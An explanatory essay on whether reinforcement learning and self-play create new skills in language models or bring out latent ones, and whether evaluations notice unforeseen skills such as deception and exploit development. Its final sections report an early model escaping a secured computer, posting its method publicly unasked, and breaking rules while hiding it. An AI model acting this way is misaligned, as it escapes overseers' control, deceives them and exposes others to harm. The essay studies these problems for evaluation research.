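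These experiments show that self-play can improve a skill that it doesn't reward, at least in some small models, when researchers want the improvement and know what to test. They are weaker evidence about skills that nobody was looking for. In Truth and Deception, one of SPIRAL's unfamiliar games, one player tries to mislead the other about which of several statements is true. Training on all three games raised the model's win rate at this game from 49.6% to 84.0%, but none of the eight tests outside the games measured whether the model had become better at misleading people.

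## Whether play creates a skill or brings out one already present

Games may teach language models very little mathematics and mostly bring out what the models have already learned from text, as the results with Molfetta and colleagues' simple bot suggest. A *latent skill* is something a model can do that its ordinary behaviour doesn't show. *Elicitation* means bringing out such a skill by prompting or further training.

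Suppose that after training on poker, a model can work out when to reroll a die. The same rise in its test score could have any of three explanations. The model may have acquired a new skill, the ability to compare the roll it has with the average of a new roll. It may have already known this method but often made mistakes, in which case poker only made it more reliable. Or it may have already been able to calculate an average and compare two numbers, but only learned to combine these skills during training.

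### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers try to tell these cases apart by giving the model many attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80% per attempt, its score rises sharply, even though it could usually have found the answer within 100 attempts before. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a similar case. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model until it solved one hard competition problem about 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning on that single problem then raised the rate above 80%.

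Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

A high pass@k isn't much use to someone who can't recognise the right answer among 100 candidates, so a more reliable model is valuable even if it has learned nothing new.

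### What models could solve before reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that training brings out skills already present comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared language models before and after training that gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The models included three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Llama model, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts.

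In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and measured the percentage it could solve as training went on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

On 821 problems that the model had not trained on, the single-attempt score rose from 10.2 to 28.3 after training, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9. If the original model had had a 10% chance of solving each problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 256 attempts. It must have had a fair chance on some problems and almost none on others, and training did little to help it solve the harder ones.

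Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the original had missed.

This is roughly what we should expect from how the training works. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the ones that earn more than the group's average reward. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. A model with a 2% success rate has about a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. With a success rate of one in 100,000, the chance is below 0.01%.

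Learning from a stronger model doesn't have this limit, because imitation can supply solutions that a model would never have found by itself. When Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained on solutions by the larger DeepSeek-R1, it beat the original model however many attempts the two were given.

One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and usually found at least one with valid reasoning. But validity is hard to judge, as one of the two solutions they print as correct shows. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model writes one total as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905, but it still gets the right answer, 73, because the errors cancel. Its final equation is sound, so it had the right idea but was lucky to get the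 number. Guessing is much harder in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests, and the results there were similar.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can bring out a skill already present by giving models rewards that couldn't teach them mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500. Training with correct rewards added 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding a particular set of wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding answers at random added 21.4.

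Part of the explanation is the model's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers and in only 28% of the others. After training with the uninformative rewards, it used code in about 90% of its answers or more. The researchers then started the original model's answers with a sentence proposing to use Python, and its score rose to 64.4% without any training. On their project page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt unrelated to the task.

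Rewarding a model by coin toss discourages a useful habit as often as it encourages it, so it is odd that the habit grows stronger. Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a limit on how far an update can change the probability of a piece of text. They calculate that without clipping the updates would cancel out on average, but that clipping tilts them towards what the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping, the improvement no longer appeared consistently.

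Memory may be another part of the explanation, since some of Qwen's apparent latent skill could be recall of answers it had already seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a test in which the same Qwen model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found clear gains for Qwen but little benefit or even harm for Llama. On a 2025 competition written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that the weak and uninformative rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

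These results show that a Qwen model can improve a lot without learning anything from the reward, though models may still learn from correct rewards. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose and then gradually fell, while its accuracy in ordinary language improved. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of real learning.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues may have stopped training too early. In ProRL, a 2025 study, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (not the SPIRAL team) trained for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

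*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 models, including a later version of the ProRL model, with the models they started from. It divides each gain in single-attempt scores into three parts: finishing more often before the text limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the same figure for problems that only the original model solved, the third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. On physics, at the text limit used in its training, the ProRL model's entire gain came from finishing on time more often.

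The limit of eight attempts makes the result stronger, because with more attempts the original would probably have solved some of the problems that seemed beyond it. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just five held up. The original model solved most of the others when given more attempts. The finding is less decisive for ProRL. If Yang had also counted problems where the original was never right but sometimes reached its length limit, the ProRL model's figure would have been 6.7 points. All the original models had also already learned to reason at length, which may have left reinforcement learning less to add.

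The starting point seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after training on worked solutions raised scores mainly when the model had a single attempt at each problem. Without the worked solutions, it raised scores for both one attempt and 32. *Ring-Zero* (2026) also skipped worked solutions, with a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt score kept climbing. The paper describes the early rise both as expanding what the model can do and as unlocking dormant abilities, which shows how hard it is to tell the two apart when a skill is too rare to observe.

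Agents that search for information are another apparent exception. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent's best result from two attempts beat the original model's best from sixteen, but training could produce this whole effect by making rare successes more common. For example, if the original model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, it has a 28% chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts. A trained model needs a success rate of only about 15% to match that in two. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) provides stronger evidence from competitive programming, where the trained model kept its lead even at 256 attempts.

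### Old skills in new combinations

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something new comes from tasks that combine simpler ones. In a 2025 experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught models functions such as f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used a similar design to find out when this works.

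Qu's models worked on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applied in that order, they turn 47261 into 72614 and then 02614. Qu taught three small models both operations separately, gave some copies a number of combined examples as well, and then used the same reinforcement learning on all of them. These are the percentages of new combined problems solved in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

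| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

In the first row, every model could perform each operation almost perfectly, but two learned nothing about combining the operations. Gemma was the exception because its occasional lucky successes gave reinforcement learning enough to build on. It had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once.

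With some combined examples, the gains went beyond what Yue and colleagues found. After 300 examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B could solve 53% of the problems within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 97%. So training can help a model reach whole solutions that it had failed to find in many attempts, as long as it sometimes gets one right.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-step combinations raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-step ones from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models could handle more numbers than in training, as well as unfamiliar solution structures. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement in combining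 skills unless earlier training had included some combined examples, and notes that this conflicts with Yuan's result. Qu's explanation for such disagreements is plausible: Yuan's models may have succeeded just often enough for learning to begin. In *OMEGA* (2025), gains on separate mathematical skills didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

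In October 2026, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* still described this question as under active debate. The evidence suggests that models improve on ordinary mathematics questions mostly by becoming more reliable, and that they can learn to combine skills in new ways when they already have each skill and occasionally succeed at the combined task. There is much less evidence that a model can learn a missing skill from rewards alone.

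### What this means for self-play and for notes

Much of SPIRAL's gain in mathematics could come from bringing out a skill the models already had. Qwen models improved a lot and Llama improved little, as in the experiments with random rewards, and training on games helped almost as much as training on maths problems. Both kinds of training may have brought out the same skill. The content of the games still mattered, because performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random. However, the training in that experiment still rewarded winning, so we can't tell from it what random rewards would have done.

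If self-play mainly brings out skills the model already had, the higher scores are still real, and self-play still produces them without maths problems. But the claim that poker taught the model to reason about expected values would be much weaker. There would still be evidence that a wider variety of games helps in practice, though it might help by bringing out more of what the model already knows. In Li and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain came from imitating a larger model, which may have taught the smaller model skills it lacked.

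The possibility that play only brings out existing skills barely affects the findings on AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents. These systems started without any training on human games or text, so they had almost nothing to bring out. An agent acting at random could in principle ride a box to a shelter, but only after an enormous number of attempts. Yue and colleagues also contrast game-playing programs that start from scratch with language models that start with a great deal of knowledge.

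The island agents are an odd case because their weights never changed. The model could already do everything they did when given the right text, so their notes worked like a very good prompt. *SkillAny* (2026) lists many other agents that store lessons as text, workflows or programs, and the same is true of any that leave the model unchanged. But nobody could have prompted the model to state how much of the agent's speed a thrown block inherits on that island, because the agent had to measure it there. The agents gained new knowledge and used it by reasoning and planning, which the model could already do.

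### Why it matters which one it is

To predict what a model will be able to do after training, testers can look for latent skills beforehand by trying better prompts, allowing more attempts or briefly fine-tuning the model on a few examples. The sentence about Python, for instance, revealed about half of the improvement that correct rewards later produced. These methods can't reveal a skill that only training will create, so testers would have to look again afterwards.

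Training can have serious effects even if it only makes an existing skill more reliable. Suppose a task takes ten steps in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, which testers could easily miss. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time. The model could already do each step, but for practical purposes it can now do a task it couldn't do before.

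### An experiment to separate them

For self-play, the experiment could use poker and problems like the one about rerolling a die:

1. Write new problems about expected value, so that the model can't have memorised them. List the parts of a solution, such as finding the probabilities, weighting the payoffs and comparing the result with a sure amount.
2. Before training, try hard to get solutions from the model. Use several prompts, worked examples, at least 1,000 attempts per problem and enough room to finish, and have people check the reasoning.
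3. Test each part separately. Qu takes the lowest success rate among the parts, because one missing part can spoil the whole solution. Then supply the first few steps of a solution and see whether the model can finish it.
4. Train one copy through self-play at poker, a second on the same games with coin-toss rewards, and a third on games by a simple bot.
5. Repeat all the tests on each copy.

If self-play only elicits a skill, the original model should match the self-play copy when given enough attempts, and the copy trained with random rewards may improve almost as much. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such rewards to estimate how much performance further training can draw out of a model without telling it which answers are right. If self-play teaches the model to combine skills, the original model should have the component skills but not produce the whole solution. If self-play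 creates a skill, at least one component should be missing at first and appear only in the copy trained through self-play.

The answer would still depend on how thoroughly the researchers had tested for the skill. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing the parts of a skill separately can also mislead. Some of Qu's models learned one operation only from combined examples and could use it in those, but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

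A fair test for the island agents would compare one agent that spends thirty hours on the island with thirty novices that spend an hour each. If the best novice did as well as the experienced agent, the long stay would have added little beyond extra chances to get lucky. Existing results suggest that it adds more than that for building towers, since the best novice built far fewer than the best experienced agent.

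## Whether evaluations would notice the skills that play builds

Nobody tested whether SPIRAL's games had made the model better at misleading people. Evaluators can't test everything, so the same could happen with any skill that nobody thinks to look for. The worry rests on four claims:

1. Evaluations test a chosen list of skills.
2. Broad training, including play, also changes skills that are not on the list.
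3. Some of those skills matter.
4. Nothing else would reveal them before people rely on the model.

If all four are true, a model could gain an important ability from play without its developers finding out in time.

Evaluators do not always work from a fixed list of skills. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic gave outside testers an early version and let them decide how to test it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has also welcomed the CRUX project, which evaluates AI in real-world settings where success is hard to define neatly. But Anthropic asked its testers to look at particular subjects, such as hacking and AI research, so they were unlikely to notice skills in other areas.

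Most skills that evaluations leave out don't matter. Riding a box, for example, is useless outside a world with the same quirk. Evaluators start with the skills that worry them most, so their list should cover known dangers much better than a random one would. It gives less protection against unforeseen skills, because evaluators can't choose to test a skill they haven't thought of.

### Twenty tests for a hundred skills

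Suppose a model has 100 skills, evaluators test 20 of them, and play improves 10 at random. The chance that none of the tested skills improves is

C(80, 10) ÷ C(100, 10) ≈ 0.095

The evaluators therefore have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one score rise. But on average they see only 2 of the 10 improvements, and they have only about a 3% chance of seeing 5 or more. If one of the 10 improved skills is dangerous, there is an 80% chance that they aren't testing it.

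So they would probably notice that the model had changed, without knowing how much. That is useful, since an unexplained rise in one score is a reason to look for others. But these figures assume that a test detects every improvement in the skill it measures. If it detects only half of them, perhaps because the gains are small, the chance of missing every improvement rises to about 34%.

The example also assumes that skills improve independently, but related skills often improve together. This helps evaluators only if they spread their tests widely. Suppose the 100 skills form 20 groups of five, and play improves every skill in two of the groups. Evaluators who use their 20 tests on one skill from each group will see two scores rise, and if they know the groups, they can infer the other eight improvements. If they instead test every skill in four groups, they have a 63% chance of seeing no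 improvement (16/20 × 15/19).

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI has measured how closely real benchmarks, or standard tests, agree by comparing how they rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

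These correlations make untested skills more predictable, but a single test helps only modestly. If the correlation between two ranks is r, knowing one rank multiplies the typical error in predicting the other by √(1 − r²). For r = 0.68 this factor is 0.73, so the error falls by 27%.

Combining tests works better. Epoch AI also calculates an overall index from many benchmarks, and its median correlation with each benchmark is 0.90, which would cut the prediction error by more than half. This correlation is slightly inflated because the index includes the benchmarks it is predicting. The lowest correlation was 0.46, which cuts the error by only 11%. An unforeseen skill may well be more like that benchmark than like a typical one.

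The correlations may also be too high. Some pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common. Some benchmarks covered models released many years apart, and a 2025 model would outscore a 2019 one on almost any test.

How much test scores tell us about untested skills also depends on why the scores rise together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single statistical component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. One possible explanation, which the article calls "deep", is that one underlying ability affects performance at everything. If so, higher scores on tested skills are good evidence of improvement in untested ones. The "contingent" explanation is that developers work separately on each skill because customers want all of them. Scores would then rise together even if the skills were unrelated, and they would be little evidence about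 a skill nobody had worked on.

The article finds some evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker component. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding and suggests that work on one skill doesn't automatically improve the others.

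Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats how far skills extend beyond training as an open question. It reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also do nearly as well at a programming benchmark in less common languages as in common ones. Some skills clearly carry over, but it is less clear whether they do so in tasks further from the training material.

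Even if two skills are strongly correlated across models, evaluators can't predict from that how play will change one model. SIMA 2 became better at video games and worse at mathematics and science, although a comparison of finished models would have suggested that these skills rise together. To predict the effects of play, researchers would need to measure many skills in several models, before and after play, and see which skills change together.

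### How Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking

Developers sometimes report skills they did not train for, and the best-known recent example is hacking by Claude Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe a test with 898 known flaws in widely used software. The model had two hours to turn each flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. It succeeded with 157 flaws, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

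Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these abilities to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". The company has also said it did not explicitly train the model to have them, which would make them a side effect of training for other things.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose author says they have no inside information, argues that Anthropic probably did train the model on cyberattacks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning well because there is plenty of software to practise on and a program can easily check whether an attack worked. The model also improved much more at hacking than at most other things, which looks more like targeted training than general progress.

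Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its statement should count for more than an outsider's guess. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on closely related tasks. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes work to make earlier Claude models better at finding and fixing flaws. An attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so some of the skill may have come from training for defence.

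Developers train models to write code and to reason because they want those skills. Anthropic's explanation is that this training also improved a closely related skill, and it doesn't involve play. The case supports the claim that broad training can improve skills it doesn't target, but it provides little evidence about whether games or free exploration would do the same.

Anthropic also tested the model's hacking skills, but the tests were too easy. According to Anthropic, the model attempted 35 challenges from the Cybench benchmark and solved each one in all ten trials. A perfect score shows that a model has a skill but not how far the skill extends. Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when the model came out.

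Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests and partly because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. Once harder tests were available, Epoch AI estimated that the released version was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because companies had also started spending much more on looking for them.

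Anthropic had the model search real software for unknown flaws instead of relying on the easy tests, and the model found thousands of them. Noticing the skill also let the company act on it. ITPro reports that while training its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce hacking ability in particular.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A test can also miss an improvement if it records only whether a model ever succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in each family need the same skill but differ in their details. Each model answered every question six times.

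Pass@k measures what a model can do at least once. To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues used pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here c is the number of correct answers in n attempts. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, any four of those attempts include at least one correct answer. But the chance that four chosen at random are all correct is C(5, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one in three.

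For a whole family, the researchers calculated the chance of getting all sixteen answers right, four for each question. These are the percentages for four of the models:

| Model | Right on a single attempt | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

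The models rarely failed because they lacked the ability entirely. When one of the top twelve models made a mistake in a family, it usually made mistakes on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Letting Claude Sonnet 5.5 reason for longer raised its chance of getting all sixteen right from 35.3% to 67.6%, while its chance of getting at least one right stayed close to 100%.

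Play could likewise make a model more reliable at something it can already do, and evaluators who look only for a single success would see no difference. Evaluators need to know the best a model can do at hacking, since one success in many attempts may be enough to do damage, but for a job such as keeping accounts they need to know how often it fails.

The exam makes models look less reliable than they generally are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while the exam was being written. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in interpreting images, so the results are weaker evidence about how models handle text.

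Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models have trouble with different things. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models were poor at counting objects, which people found easy. Evaluators who choose tests by what people find difficult may therefore leave out skills in which a model is weak or has recently improved.

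### Letting a model look for skills

One way to go beyond a fixed list is to have a model invent the tests, as Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) did in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One language model acts as a "scientist" and another as its "subject":

1. The scientist looks at a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one, with instructions and a method of scoring.
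2. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success counts as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

Lu and colleagues first used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in both roles. In 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks for about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two steps and failed to make the replacement.

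In a survey, people considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring agreed fairly well with human judgements, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means the scorer found every real success and reported no false ones. Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where an unexpected skill would be most interesting, and the scorer counted slightly too many attempts as successes.

Lu and colleagues count one of GPT-4o's answers as a success and present it as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, but neither the task nor the answer makes sense. The task is to identify a solid object from three views of it. The front view seems to be 7 units tall, a 4-unit square with a triangle 3 units high on top, while the side view is 5 units tall, so no object fits both. GPT-4o called the object a pyramid 3 units high and then gave its total height as 5.

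The search was also far from complete, since about a fifth of the scientist's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the scientist and GPT-4o remained the subject, the search produced 2,873 new tasks, including stranger ones such as inventing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. The results therefore depend heavily on which tasks the scientist proposes, and Lu and colleagues suggest using several models.

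To look for effects of play, researchers could test a model on the same tasks before and after it plays, then have the scientist invent more tasks for the trained version. With 1,330 tasks and the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about 67 apparent changes from chance alone, so they would have to retest any promising ones with fresh questions.

This would still miss many skills, because Lu and colleagues used text tasks that the subject answers in one turn, while the island agents needed a body and hours of experiments to discover the mid-jump throw. A scientist model could instead set tasks in a simulated world, like the probe tasks that XLand's designers wrote by hand.

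Epoch AI points out that tests before release can't set a limit on what a model will be able to do if it keeps learning while people use it. The island agents are a small example, since a test of the model before its thirty hours would not have covered what it later wrote in its notes. Models don't always learn from use, though. Epoch AI has models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no improvement from one game to the next.

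### Having a skill and being disposed to use it

Evaluators couldn't predict what a model will do even from a complete list of its skills. They would also need to know its *dispositions*, which are tendencies to act in certain ways without instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, but its testers had directed the model to attack and given it access. The result is evidence of skill, but it doesn't show whether the model would attack unasked. Marquardt and colleagues' test of aggression in rats measured only disposition, not skill.

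A single incident can show both a model's skill and its disposition. Anthropic describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did so, which showed skill. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked, which revealed something about its disposition.

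Anthropic considered the finished model its best-behaved so far but probably also its riskiest. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, and people give it harder work with less supervision. If a model is half as likely as its predecessor to do something reckless at each opportunity but gets ten times as many opportunities, it will do so five times as often. A skill gained through play could therefore make a model more dangerous even if its dispositions stayed the same.

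Testing is especially likely to miss rare dispositions. During internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, an evaluation with 1,000 similar interactions would have about a 1% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Anthropic's automated audits also had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, where reckless behaviour occurred. The company did not know how serious the risk was when it first let staff use the model, and learned more from that use. This use outside formal tests revealed the problem before general release, but only after people had begun to rely on the model.

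For SPIRAL's game of deception, evaluators could test skill and disposition separately. To test skill, they could tell the model to mislead someone, both before and after training, and compare how well it does. To test disposition, they could give both versions tasks in which a lie would help but nobody asks for one. If the trained model lies more successfully when told to but no more often when left to choose, training has improved its ability to deceive without making it more inclined to deceive.
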